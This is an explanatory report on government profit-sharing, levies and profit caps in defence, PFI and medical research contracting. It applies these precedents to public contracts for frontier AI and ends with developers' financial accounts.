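Equity has not replaced grants throughout the programme. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) warned applicants for research money that the department might expect a share of the gains, such as an equity stake. But according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a more recent funding notice also allows loans and "non-dilutive" awards, which do not reduce existing owners' shares of the company.

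### Britain's levy on military technology

Britain has charged for commercial use of defence research for decades. The Ministry of Defence (2016) describes its commercial exploitation levy as a form of royalty. If the ministry helps pay for a company to develop a product and the company later sells it to someone else, the company owes the ministry part of the proceeds.

An agreement with the armoured-vehicle maker Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land, the Ministry of Defence's *Commercial Exploitation of Defence Equipment Developed at Government Expense*, has the following rates:

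- 7.5% of the selling price for using the design;
- another 2.5% for using tools that the ministry paid for;
- 33.3% of the receipts if the company licenses another manufacturer.

For a sale above £30 million, the two sides are supposed to agree on a share of the profit before the company signs the contract. If they can't agree, the 7.5% rate applies.

A levy on price is easy to calculate, but it can take all the profit from a sale with a thin margin, so the company can ask in advance for a reduction, called an abatement. Suppose it sells equipment for £10 million that costs £9 million to make. The normal levy of 10% would be £1 million, the entire profit. Under abatement, the ministry takes the first 0.5% of profit on cost, or £45,000, because the company is using government-funded tools. The company keeps the next 5%, or £450,000, and they split the remaining £505,000 equally. The ministry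 gets £297,500 in total and the company gets £702,500. Above a profit of 25% on cost, the ministry's share at these levy rates would rise to two-thirds.

The ministry again needs cost data when it considers an abatement, because it has to know the profit on the sale. It will agree to an abatement only if the company's accounting system can show its allowable costs. For all sales, the company's auditor must certify the figures every year, and the ministry and the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, can inspect the books. The ministry can deduct unpaid levy from whatever it owes the company under other contracts.

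The easiest legal way for a company to pay less levy is to develop the next version privately. It owes levy on a derivative only as far as is "reasonable in the circumstances", and that wording is open to dispute.

The levy raised between £15 million and £44 million a year from 1986 to 1994, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. Receipts reached £90.5 million in 1996–97 (Hansard, 1998) but fell to between £10 million and £15 million a year in the early 2000s (Hansard, 2004). They were £12.5 million in 2014–15.

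These results are hard to judge. When an MP asked which products the money came from, a minister replied that the ministry did not hold this information centrally (Hansard, 1998). In Hansard's *Commercial Exploitation Levy* (2001), another minister declined to disclose the rates. Nobody outside the ministry can say what share of the gains it recovered without knowing what it spent on the products and how much the companies sold. The ministry said it aimed to collect as much as possible without harming sales, so low receipts could partly reflect a deliberate choice.

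### Why America narrowed its version

The Pentagon used to charge companies in a similar way. It divided a product's development cost by the number of units it expected buyers to purchase, and charged the company that amount for each unit it sold elsewhere. This method, called recoupment, was meant to recover the public's costs, whereas a levy can continue after the government has recovered them.

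In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ended the charges on companies' own sales, arguing that they made American products less competitive. The Arms Export Control Act still requires a charge when the US government sells major defence equipment to another government. But the president can waive it in some cases, for example if the United States would probably lose the sale because of the charge.

The United States and Britain also waive the charges for each other. Under DFARS's *225.873-1 Policy*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, a contractor must identify any British levy in its price, and the American official must request the waiver before awarding the contract. If either forgets, the Pentagon may pay a levy it didn't owe.

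The concern about competitiveness would be stronger for frontier AI. A business can switch models more easily than an air force can change aircraft, and can also use models whose weights are free to download. A developer that had to add a levy to its price might lose customers to rivals that didn't.

### The Norfolk and Norwich hospital

Under Britain's Private Finance Initiative (PFI), private companies built hospitals, schools and roads, and public bodies paid them an annual charge for decades. Lenders typically put up 90% of the money and shareholders 10%. Lending was riskiest during construction. Once the project was open, the company could often borrow more money, at a lower interest rate and for longer. Its shareholders could then take much of their future income as cash immediately.

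Octagon, the consortium behind the Norfolk and Norwich hospital, refinanced in December 2003, about two years after the hospital opened. It raised its borrowing from £197 million to £306 million, according to the trade magazine Building. The National Audit Office's *The Refinancing of the Norfolk and Norwich PFI Hospital* (2005) found that the gain from the refinancing was worth £115.5 million in present value.

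The 1998 contract had not entitled the hospital trust to any of this. But in 2002 the Treasury had negotiated a voluntary code with the industry, the UK government's *Refinancing of Early PFI Transactions* (2002), under which companies would generally share 30% of their refinancing gains on early contracts. Octagon divided its gain in three parts:

| Part of the gain | Amount | Trust's share | Trust received |
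|---|---|---|---|
| Making up for returns below Octagon's original forecast | £5.8 million | None | £0 |
| Lengthening the contract | £5.0 million | 50% | £2.5 million |
| The rest | £104.7 million | 30% | £31.4 million |
| Total | £115.5 million | 29% | £33.9 million |

The shareholders' internal rate of return, the annual return implied by the timing of their payments, rose from 15.9% to 60.4%. That increase exaggerates the windfall, because the rate rises steeply when investors get their money early. In present value, they ended up with £117 million, about two and a half times the £47.3 million they had expected when they signed.

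The trust accepted a longer contract and a larger bill if it ended the contract early. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called the trust's share "a poor deal", as reported in The Independent's *Consortium condemned over £100m windfall profit from NHS*. This was partly because of the code, which let public bodies refuse to take on larger liabilities but, if they agreed, stopped them from asking for more than 30% in return unless their contract already allowed it. The trust therefore couldn't use its power to reject the refinancing terms to bargain for a better share.

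### Bigger shares, but not always more money

The Treasury required a 50% public share in new contracts from 2002. In 2008 it raised this to 60% of gains between £1 million and £3 million and 70% of anything above that, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to the Refinancing Arrangements for PFI*. The 2008 rates would have given the trust about £80 million of the whole Norfolk and Norwich gain. For contracts completed after April 2012, public bodies were to receive 90% of any gain from a fall in lenders' profit margins, according to Mondaq's *SoPC4 amended refinancing provisions*.

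The Treasury reasoned that better loan terms did not come mainly from companies becoming more efficient. This is a good reason for a large public share, but companies still have to arrange the refinancing, and they may not bother if they can keep only a small part of the gain. The 2008 rules therefore let public bodies ask a company to seek new loan offers, at most once every two years.

The National Audit Office's *Update on PFI debt refinancing and the PFI equity market* (2006) found that public bodies had secured £137 million from refinancing by February 2006. The voluntary code accounted for £71.5 million of this, well below the £175 million to £200 million that officials had predicted in 2002. Three hospitals provided most of the money. After the auditors criticised two of those deals, refinancing under the code almost stopped.

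The shortfall doesn't necessarily mean the code failed, because the prediction relied on very few examples and some of the refinancings that never happened might have left hospitals with large new liabilities. Most companies that refinanced followed the code, but the owners of three road projects shared nothing. In two of these cases, the companies had started work before the code existed and said they probably wouldn't have gone ahead if they'd had to share.

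The parties also had to agree on how to measure the gain. At Darent Valley Hospital, the company argued that the standard discount rate of 21% would give the hospital trust too much. They compromised on 15%, which cost the trust £1.4 million.

By 2012, refinancing was no longer producing returns of 50% to 70% on newer contracts, but investors could still take their gains early by selling their shares in the project company. The National Audit Office's *Equity investment in privately financed projects* (2012) found that sellers had typically earned 15% to 30% a year, and that public bodies had no contractual right to any of the gain. In its example, investors put in £1.7 million in 2005 and sold for £7 million in 2010, earning 34% a year. The buyers accepted 8% a year because the risky stage was over. Some of the sellers' profit was fair payment for taking that risk, but refinancing gains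 also arise because a project has become safer, and the public does get a share of those.

Even a contractual right to a share can be hard to enforce. The National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018) reported that some project companies were withholding insurance savings they were supposed to pass on. One eventually returned more than £100,000 after it failed to justify keeping the money. The companies appointed and paid the insurance brokers who calculated the public's share.

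The table summarises the four arrangements.

| | CHIPS upside-sharing | UK levy | US recoupment | PFI refinancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Project beats its forecast by an agreed margin | Sale or licence to another customer | Sale to another customer | New loan terms produce a gain |
| **Base** | Project's free cash flow | Price, licence receipts or profit | Development cost per unit | Present value of the gain |
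| **Public share** | Negotiated, up to 75% of the grant | 7.5% of price in one agreement, plus 2.5% for tools | Fixed charge per unit | 30% under the code, later 50% to 90% |
| **Who checks** | Commerce Department | Company's auditor, ministry and National Audit Office | Pentagon | Public body and its advisers |
| **Ways to avoid paying** | Move profit out of the project, or renegotiate | Develop a new version privately, or seek an abatement | Obtain a waiver | Sell shares instead |

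### Contributions to the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, reverses the usual arrangement. Companies contribute to it in the hope of earning revenue later, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). In July 2026, for example, Google Public Sector announced $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits for researchers. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, told Host that companies would invest first "and then the revenue will flow".

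Google's contribution may cost it much less than $40 million. If that figure uses list prices and the services cost half as much to provide, the real cost is $20 million. In return, thousands of potential customers become used to its tools. The department could reduce the risk of lock-in by having researchers keep their data and software in formats that work with other models, and by setting the price of further use before the credits run out.

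The public may also be contributing more than it seems. The department's national laboratories have supercomputers, unusual scientific data and experts who can check a model's answers. A company could use any of these to improve a model it sells elsewhere, and the department could charge for that use.

Computing power is the easiest to value, because cloud companies sell it. A government that provides it for a training run could claim a share of the return, as with the cash grant in the earlier example, or charge the market price.

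Data are much harder to price. An agency's records might be worthless to a developer or provide the only examples of some important task, and neither side may know which until after training. Agreeing on a fee beforehand would at least avoid the need to work out later how much of a model's success came from those records. Expert testing is a service with a known cost, so the government could charge for it by the hour.

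A guaranteed order needs more care. It reduces the risk of training a new model only if the government pays even when the training fails. In the first section's example, a developer invested $1 billion in a model with one chance in four of success, and success had to pay $5 billion. Let *F* be the amount that the government will pay if the model fails. The payoff needed from success falls to

[*I* × (1 + *r*) − (1 − *p*) × *F*] / *p*

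If *F* is $200 million, a successful model needs to bring in only $4.4 billion, including any government payment. Few agencies would agree to pay for a failed model. An ordinary order, which pays only if the model works, gives the developer a customer but leaves it with the whole loss from failure. Such an order is therefore a weak basis for the government to claim a share of the developer's other profits.

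### Adapting the terms to AI

Britain's standard levy agreement for software, the Ministry of Defence's *Commercial Exploitation of Computer Software Developed at Government Expense*, already covers several situations that would arise with AI. It applies when a company lets customers use a program without giving them a copy, which is how developers sell access to most frontier models. A company must agree on a levy before it sells new software that it developed using the original, or before it releases the original to the public. A developer could owe money under similar terms if it used a publicly funded model to train a cheaper one, or if it published the funded model's weights.

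Those terms would work best for a model the government had largely paid for. Suppose an agency instead spends $5 million adapting a model that cost $1 billion to train. A 7.5% levy on the adapted version would be reasonable if the developer sold it separately. But if the developer put the improvements into its main model, the same levy on $20 billion of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, far too much for a $5 million contribution.

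Taking shares in the developer would avoid having to trace each contribution, but it would make the government both a customer and an owner. If the government owned 9.9% of a developer and overpaid it by $100 million, the value of the government's shares would rise by only about $9.9 million, and by less after tax. Officials might also hesitate to switch to a rival if that would reduce the value of those shares.

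A levy is also hard to apply because developers replace their leading models within months, whereas a PFI hospital contract lasts for decades. A levy on one named model could soon become worthless. If it also covered the model's successors, the agency and the developer would have to agree how much of each new model came from the original public work. An agency that made only a small contribution would usually do better to ask for a lower price on its own order, because it would benefit while still using the model.

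## The case for leaving profits uncapped

Opponents of profit limits think a government should judge an offer by its price and let the supplier keep whatever it earns at that price. They argue that competition lowers prices over time, and that the prospect of a large profit leads companies to cut costs and pay for research that may fail. They also warn that capable companies have other customers and will stop selling to a government that insists on auditing their books and capping their profits.

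### High profits and rival suppliers

Suppose a service costs $8 to provide and sells for $10. The supplier finds a way to halve its cost to $4 and cuts its price by a quarter to $7.50. Its profit rises from $2 to $3.50, and the customer saves $2.50. Acquisition Talk's *What profits should we be willing to pay defense firms?* (2019) uses an example with these proportions to show that a supplier can earn much more while serving its customer better. The high profit also attracts other companies, which copy the method or improve on it, and the price falls toward the new cost.

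A profit cap of 25% of cost could have prevented this cost reduction. The supplier was already at the cap, making $2 on a cost of $8. After halving its cost to $4, it could have charged only $5, and its profit would have fallen to $1.

The argument depends on rivals being able to respond. Nobody undercut TransDigm on parts that only TransDigm made, however profitable they were. Supporters of caps reply that a cap needs to apply only to sole-source contracts, where there is no competition to disrupt. That answers much of the objection, but a company deciding whether to compete for a first contract will also consider what it could earn on later ones.

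Frontier AI falls somewhere in between. A high profit on one model gives rival developers a reason to offer something cheaper, but that is little help to an agency that can't easily switch.

### Why a capped supplier stops saving

Economists often describe a contract by how it divides a saving. Let *C\** be the cost that both sides expect, *F* the profit they agree on, and *C* the actual cost. Let *s* be the share of any saving or overrun that falls to the supplier, from 0 to 1. The supplier's profit is then

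profit = *F* + *s* × (*C\** − *C*)

A fixed-price contract has an *s* of 1, and a contract that reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee has an *s* of 0. In the case-file example from the first section, *C\** was $9 million and *F* was $1 million. If the cost falls to $7 million, the supplier earns $3 million when *s* is 1, $2 million when *s* is one half and $1 million when *s* is 0.

Saving money usually takes effort. Suppose the supplier has to spend $500,000 on engineers to find the $2 million saving, and can't charge their time to the contract. The supplier makes money only if its share of the saving, *s*, is above 25%. At 20% it won't do the work, and the agency loses the $1.6 million it would have received.

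A profit cap reduces *s* to zero once the supplier's profit reaches the cap. The table shows the supplier's profit on a $10 million fixed-price contract under different rules, before deducting the engineers' pay.

| Actual cost | No cap | Profit capped at $2 million | Profit capped at 15% of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $8 million | $2 million | $2 million | $1.2 million |
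| $7 million | $3 million | $2 million | $1.05 million |
| $6 million | $4 million | $2 million | $0.9 million |

With profit capped at $2 million, the supplier gains nothing by cutting its cost below $8 million. The percentage cap is worse, because the supplier's profit peaks at about $1.3 million, when its cost is about $8.7 million, and any further saving reduces the profit it may keep. At that peak the supplier owes no refund, so the agency pays the full $10 million and the cap saves it nothing. A supplier that could do the work for $7 million would gain by adding $1.7 million of unnecessary costs, unless an auditor noticed.

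Governments have long known about this problem. During the First World War, the United States paid many suppliers their costs plus a percentage of those costs. *Survey of DoD Profit Policy and Further Analysis of the Estimation Theory* (Boll, 1999), a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, mentions an allegation that Bethlehem Steel made a profit of 18% of its warship sales this way. American law now forbids such contracts. Britain's formula for defence contracts is less dangerous when it uses estimated costs, because the parties fix the profit before the work begins and padding the work afterward doesn't increase it. But a supplier that saves money on one contract may face a lower estimate, and so a lower profit, on the next. Acquisition Talk points out that a contractor that negotiates twice the cost earns twice the profit.

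A sharing band like Britain's avoids the worst of this because the supplier's share, *s*, falls in steps and never reaches zero. In the top band, though, the supplier keeps too little of each further saving to pay for much engineering.

High values of *s* also have drawbacks. The supplier bears more of any overrun, so it will ask for a higher price to cover the risk. It also gains more from exaggerating its expected costs. In the formula, adding a dollar to *C\** during negotiation increases profit by exactly as much as cutting a dollar from *C*, and persuading an official to accept a higher *C\** is often easier than reducing *C*.

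The Pentagon relied heavily on incentive contracts in the 1960s (Fisher 1968, *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting*). The economist Oliver Williamson doubted that adjusting profit incentives would do much to improve performance (Williamson 1967, *The Economics of Defense Contracting*). In a study for RAND, he argued that companies could often adapt in ways that undid the intended savings. He preferred to reduce uncertainty about the task before negotiating the contract, because officials who understand the work better are harder to mislead about *C\**. Removing a cap gives the supplier a reason to save money, but it doesn't ensure that the government agreed to a sensible price.

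### Caps on return on capital

A government could avoid rewarding high running costs by limiting profit as a share of capital instead, but this can lead companies to overinvest. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modelled a monopoly whose regulator caps its return on capital, and applied the model to American telephone and telegraph companies. If the cap is higher than the cost of raising money, the company makes a surplus on each extra dollar it invests, so it uses more capital than the work requires.

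Suppose investors require a return of 10%, the regulator allows 15%, and the equipment doesn't wear out. A monopoly supplier can provide the same service in two ways.

| | Less equipment | More equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100 million | $200 million |
| Running costs per year | $30 million | $25 million |
| Return that investors require | $10 million | $20 million |
| True cost per year | $40 million | $45 million |
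| Most it may charge | $45 million | $55 million |
| Surplus for the owners | $5 million | $10 million |

The second method wastes $5 million a year, but the company prefers it because it doubles the surplus. Customers pay $10 million more for the same service. Lowering the allowed return to 10% would remove the surplus, but the company would then have no financial reason to prefer either method.

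Averch and Johnson also found that such a company might enter other regulated markets and sell there at a loss. The capital it used there would raise the profit it could earn overall, and its low prices could drive out more efficient competitors.

The theory assumes that customers can't switch to another supplier, and economists who later tested it on electricity companies got conflicting results. For AI, the problem would depend on how the government counted capital. Developers use many chips and can own them or rent computing power from a cloud company. A cap that counted only the chips a developer owned would reward it for buying chips even when renting was cheaper. The developer might also be slow to adopt a technique that let it serve the same customers with half the hardware.

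### Production profits as prizes

The incentives discussed so far concern work that a supplier already has. In *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989), the economist William Rogerson focused on incentives before the government chooses a supplier. He argued that the Pentagon's rules create prizes for innovation, in the form of high profits on production contracts, and that they have to do so.

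A government can't easily pay for a good idea directly, because it is hard to specify a new invention in a contract or to prove how good it is. It can let the company with the best design make money by building it. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, explain how this works for a large weapon programme:

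1. Companies compete for a contract to develop the weapon.
2. The winner then receives a series of fixed-price contracts to produce it, often for many years.
3. It finds cheaper ways to build each batch and keeps the savings.
4. The Pentagon eventually discovers the lower cost and reduces its offers, but it negotiates each contract before it knows the actual costs of the previous one.
5. During that delay, the winner earns more than it could from a similarly risky investment elsewhere.

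The companies know this from the start, so they spend more on their designs in the hope of winning. If two equally matched companies compete for production profits worth $1 billion, each has an expected prize of $500 million and might spend up to that amount on its design. The winner's accounts would later show a large profit, but neither company would have expected an excess return when it committed its money. If a cap reduced the production profits to $200 million, each company could sensibly spend at most $100 million on its design.

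Accounting data measure the size of these prizes poorly, so Rogerson used share prices. If two companies are competing for a $1 billion prize, investors value each as if it owned half the prize until the Pentagon announces the winner. The winner's value should then rise by $500 million and the loser's should fall by $500 million, so the two changes together equal the size of the prize. Rogerson used this method on 12 major aerospace projects and found that the prizes were large.

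Adding the winner's gain to the loser's loss measures the prize accurately only if investors thought the companies were evenly matched. If the prize was worth $1 billion and investors gave the eventual winner an 80% chance, the winner's value would rise by only $200 million and the loser's would fall by $200 million, for a sum of $400 million. If the weaker company won instead, the sum would be $1.6 billion. Since the favourite wins more often, the sum is too low on average.

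Boll later tried the method on four missile contracts awarded between 1971 and 1994. He compared each company's shares with the stock market for six days around the announcement, to remove price changes unrelated to the award.

| Missile | Change in winner's value | Change in losers' value | Implied prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | +$56.8 million | −$1.0 million | $57.9 million |
| HARM | +$36.5 million | −$0.3 million | $36.8 million |
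| Harpoon | −$21.0 million | −$29.4 million | $8.4 million |
| Sparrow | −$28.8 million | −$1.0 million | −$27.8 million |

Boll reports an average prize of $32.7 million, but he counts the Sparrow result as positive when, by the method's logic, it is negative. Correcting this lowers the average to $18.8 million. Two of the four winners lost value when they won, so other news was probably moving the shares. Boll considered the results inconclusive because he had studied so few contracts. They show how noisy the method can be for a single award, but they don't refute Rogerson.

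Rogerson's argument doesn't require the government to abandon profit rules. The prizes he described arose in a system that regulated profit but adjusted slowly to falling costs. *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (Rogerson, 1992) treats profit as several payments with different purposes, and Boll summarises his recommendations as ways to make those payments more accurate. For example, he wanted to stop paying contractors for risk on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, since they bear none.

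The prize also has to remain at risk. Dominy and colleagues argue that it motivates a contractor only to the extent that the government can take it away by ending the programme, buying fewer units or bringing in a second manufacturer. They add that no direct evidence shows these competitions bring the price down to cost. TransDigm's prices after a takeover are hard to justify as a prize of this kind, because the Pentagon had few ways to put them at risk and the design work had been finished long before.

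For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is a prototype that leads to a production contract without further competition. A developer may accept little money for the prototype because it hopes to profit later, and a cap on the production contract would weaken that incentive. But governments are almost the only customers for a fighter aircraft, whereas a frontier developer's main reward is what it can earn from everyone who uses its model.

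### Will suppliers leave?

Companies that sell mainly to private customers can respond to a cap by declining government work. The National Interest's *Rethinking Profit Policy In Defense Acquisition* says that defence companies earn half the average profit margin of S&P 500 companies, and argues that innovative companies will therefore choose commercial markets. *A Streamlined Approach to Weapon Systems Research, Development & Acquisition* similarly argues that the Pentagon lacks effective access to the best commercial suppliers, and criticises its oversight as costly and inefficient. Congress evidently finds this argument persuasive, since it exempted nontraditional contractors from certifying their costs.

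The comparison of margins is less convincing than it sounds, because a defence contractor often needs less of its own capital for each sale. Boll lists 13 academic studies that compared defence profits with commercial ones between 1958 and 1983. Five found higher profits in defence, two found lower and five found little difference. The remaining study found that defence was more profitable in the 1950s and less profitable in the 1960s.

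Aircraft makers were reluctant to sign contracts under the 8% profit limit in 1940. This is better evidence that caps deter companies than the departures from defence after the Cold War. Sapolsky and Gholz note in *The Defense Monopoly* that Ford, IBM, General Electric and Goodyear sold their defence businesses during the mergers of that period. But the Pentagon was then cutting its budget and had encouraged the industry to shrink, and Congress had removed the last percentage limits on profit more than a decade earlier.

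An audit can deter a company even when the cap is generous. Suppose a developer would have to spend $5 million on an accounting system that met the government's rules. It would probably do so to keep a contract that earned it $20 million after the cap, but not for a $2 million prototype. A government that wants caps without losing new suppliers should therefore exempt small contracts, though TransDigm's sales show how much a company can overcharge through contracts that are individually small.

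### The reasonable pricing clause

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from medicine. In 1987 Burroughs Wellcome launched AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, at $8,000 to $10,000 a year. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had helped develop it, and the price angered Congress and patients.

NIH responded in 1989 by adding a "reasonable pricing" clause to exclusive licences, which give a single company the right to use a government invention, and to cooperative research and development agreements, in which a company and a government laboratory work together. Under these cooperative agreements, the company may contribute money, staff and materials, and it gets a chance to license whatever government scientists invent.

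The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. NIH could ask a company for confidential documents to justify its price. But the model licence said that the company could make a reasonable profit and that no agency could dictate prices. As of 1994, NIH had never enforced the clause, and consumer representatives on an NIH panel questioned whether the agency could.

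About ten companies still said they would not sign agreements that contained the clause, according to NIH (1994). They included Pfizer, Abbott, Merck and Upjohn, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. Some NIH scientists reported that they could no longer get experimental compounds from companies. One who was looking for a safer epilepsy drug couldn't get a compound that a company had already made, though the panel that heard this account was not sure the clause was the reason.

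NIH removed the clause in April 1995. Its director, Harold Varmus, said the clause had driven companies away from useful research without giving the public enough in return. NIH noted that none of the six products developed under its research agreements so far had involved an exclusive licence, so the clause had given the public little protection. It also said its expertise was in medical research, not pricing.

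The number of agreements fell after 1989 and rose sharply after the repeal, which seemed to support Varmus. James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) disputes this reading in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (2021). He points out that NIH introduced a new type of agreement in 1996, mainly for sharing research materials.

| Fiscal year | Standard agreements | Materials agreements |
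|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10 | Did not exist |
| 1988 | 20 | Did not exist |
| 1989 | 42 | Did not exist |
| 1990–95, average | 32 | Did not exist |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 |
| 1999–2001, average | 42 | 76 |

Love is right that most of the apparent surge in agreements came from the new category. Opponents of pricing clauses report a jump from 32 agreements to 153 in 1997 by counting both categories together, but there were 32 standard agreements that year, the same as the average under the clause.

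But his figures don't show that the clause was harmless. Standard agreements averaged about 41 a year in the six years after the repeal, 28% more than in the six years from 1990. Love replies that NIH's budget also grew, so that it signed fewer agreements per dollar after the repeal than before. But most of that budget goes to universities and other outside institutions, while these agreements involve NIH's own laboratories. The earlier figures are hard to interpret too. The number of agreements doubled each year until NIH adopted the clause, but Congress had authorised them only in 1986, and no new programme can double for long. NIH had also begun asking some companies for such terms in late 1987, so 1988 is not a clean baseline.

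The new materials agreements may even have been the kind of cooperation the clause discouraged. The company with the epilepsy compound wanted rights to anything NIH discovered using it, which an ordinary transfer of materials didn't provide. Some companies that signed materials agreements might have refused if the clause had still been in force. Love, however, thinks NIH had mostly given a new name to an existing arrangement.

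Love also notes that an index of biotechnology shares closed at the same level on the day of the repeal as on the day before. This is weak evidence, because only 2% of NIH's licences came from these agreements and investors had no strong reason to care.

When the clause did affect a price, companies could accept the result. *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal to Require License Holders to Provide Access* (Love, 2024) describes two drugs that Bristol-Myers Squibb sold under versions of it. For ddI, an AIDS drug, the government could license competitors if the company failed to justify its price, and the company priced it below AZT. For the cancer drug Taxol, officials listed 15 other cancer drugs and asked the company to charge no more than their median price. A Bristol-Myers executive told Congress that the process had worked "exceptionally well".

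The clause was a weak price review, not a profit cap, because officials compared Taxol's price with the prices of other drugs instead of with its cost. They therefore accepted any excess return those other prices contained. Bristol-Myers benefited, charging $4.87 a milligram for a drug that the government had been making for $0.25, after NIH had paid for most of the research.

This makes it difficult to apply the episode to caps. If companies walked away from a clause this mild, they might object even more to a strict limit. But industry members of the 1994 panel said their main problem was not knowing when or how the government might intervene. A formula that a company could calculate before signing would remove much of that uncertainty, even if it allowed less profit. NIH's experience is a much better argument against vague promises of fairness than against a published percentage.

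The companies had to decide whether to start research that might never lead to a product, while an AI developer with a finished model only has to decide whether one more sale is worthwhile. Even a capped price may cover the cost of serving that customer. The NIH evidence is therefore more relevant to joint research, such as the Genesis Mission, than to subscriptions for civil servants.

### The size of the customer

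The argument that caps discourage research depends on how much of a company's revenue they affect. In the first section's example, a developer spent $1 billion on a model with one chance in four of success, and needed $5 billion from a success. Suppose the government provided 1% of that revenue, or $50 million, and a cap took away half of the government's share. The developer would receive $4.975 billion, and would need a 25.13% chance of success instead of 25% to justify the investment. Nobody can estimate a new model's prospects that precisely, so the cap would make no practical difference.

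If the government provided half the revenue, the same cap would reduce the payoff to $3.75 billion. The developer would then need a one-in-three chance of success, and investors would refuse to fund the model. Rogerson's argument applies as fully to a company in this position as it does to a maker of fighter aircraft.

Most frontier developers probably resemble the first case much more than the second. Supporters of caps can fairly reply that one government's contracts are too small to affect the pace of AI research. But that also weakens the argument for caps, because a developer that gets only 1% of its revenue from a customer can refuse the cap and lose very little.

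A government can improve its bargaining position by offering something the company can't get elsewhere. In 1983 Bristol-Myers wanted seven more years as the only seller of cisplatin, a cancer drug invented with NIH money. The government gave it five, on the condition that the company cut its price by 30% and provide $35 million for independent research. During the Covid pandemic, the government placed very large orders, and KEI (2025) reports that Regeneron, Sanofi, Moderna and Pfizer all accepted contract terms that limited their prices. Pfizer was among the companies that had rejected NIH's clause in the 1990s.

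Ordinary purchases of AI give a government no comparable advantage. It could combine the orders of all its departments, but the market for official use is small, so they would still be a small share of the developer's sales. It could also impose a cap by law, as Congress did for ships and aircraft in 1934, but shipyards and aircraft makers then depended on the Navy far more than a frontier developer depends on any agency today.

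The government has more bargaining power when it orders a model that only it can use, such as one trained on classified data, because the developer can't threaten to sell the finished model to someone else. The developer can still refuse to build the model, and a profit cap makes refusal more likely unless the government also pays for the training. When the government buys a standard model, an agency that is already locked in may have more to lose than the developer if they can't agree on terms.

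## Whether AI suppliers earn excess returns on public contracts

A profit cap can save the public money only if suppliers would otherwise earn more than they needed to, and it isn't obvious that AI developers would. One leading developer is losing very large sums, another made its first operating profit in the spring of 2026, and federal agencies have recently paid a dollar or less for some of the best models. But a company can lose money overall and still overcharge one customer, and it can give a product away because it expects to charge more later.

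### The developers' accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron obtained documents showing OpenAI's results for 2025, which TechSpot summarises.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

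In 2025, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after paying its cost of revenue, which probably consists mostly of the computing needed to answer users. That was 43% of revenue, up from 28% the year before. OpenAI spent more than three times that amount on research, and would have lost about $1.7 billion even without that spending.

OpenAI's revenue was 74% above its cost of revenue, but it made a loss of $20.92 billion. Which figure is better evidence of whether it overcharges depends on whether research belongs in the cost of an order, and readers can't settle that from the accounts.

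Anthropic's figures are more recent because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before a planned public share sale. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it returned to an operating loss the next quarter.

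| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating result | Loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | About −12% | 19% | 15% |

The first-quarter margin is an estimate derived from the half-year figure in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, which reports adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, for the six months to June.

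The adjusted margins exclude share-based pay and, in the third quarter, $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. A test for excess returns should count share-based pay as a cost, because issuing new shares to staff shrinks the owners' stakes. The case for excluding the donation charge is stronger. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts.

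Anthropic's net losses are much larger, but they are almost no use for judging its prices. It lost about $80 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because of convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and under accounting rules it must record the increase as a loss.

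Return on capital would instead overstate Anthropic's profitability. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, because it rented nearly all its computing power. Dividing its profit by the equipment it owned would produce a very high return, even though it still carries much of the risk. It has signed seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, according to Tully, and it can't cancel 70% of them by value. The amended prospectus puts its total spending commitments at about $895.4 billion. Williams estimates that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the computing.

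Palantir, by contrast, generally uses frontier models that others have trained, and its results show that a company can make a lot of money selling AI-related software to governments. In 2025 it had revenue of about $4.5 billion, a little over half of it from governments, and an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 32% of revenue.

Palantir's margin doesn't prove that it earns excess returns. The company started in 2003, and its investors waited until 2023 for its first annual profit. Palantir is one of the few AI companies that report separate figures for government and commercial customers, but it allocates only the direct costs of providing and selling the software between them. It doesn't allocate research and general overheads, so its final profit from government customers is unknown.

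### One good year and the return over a lifetime

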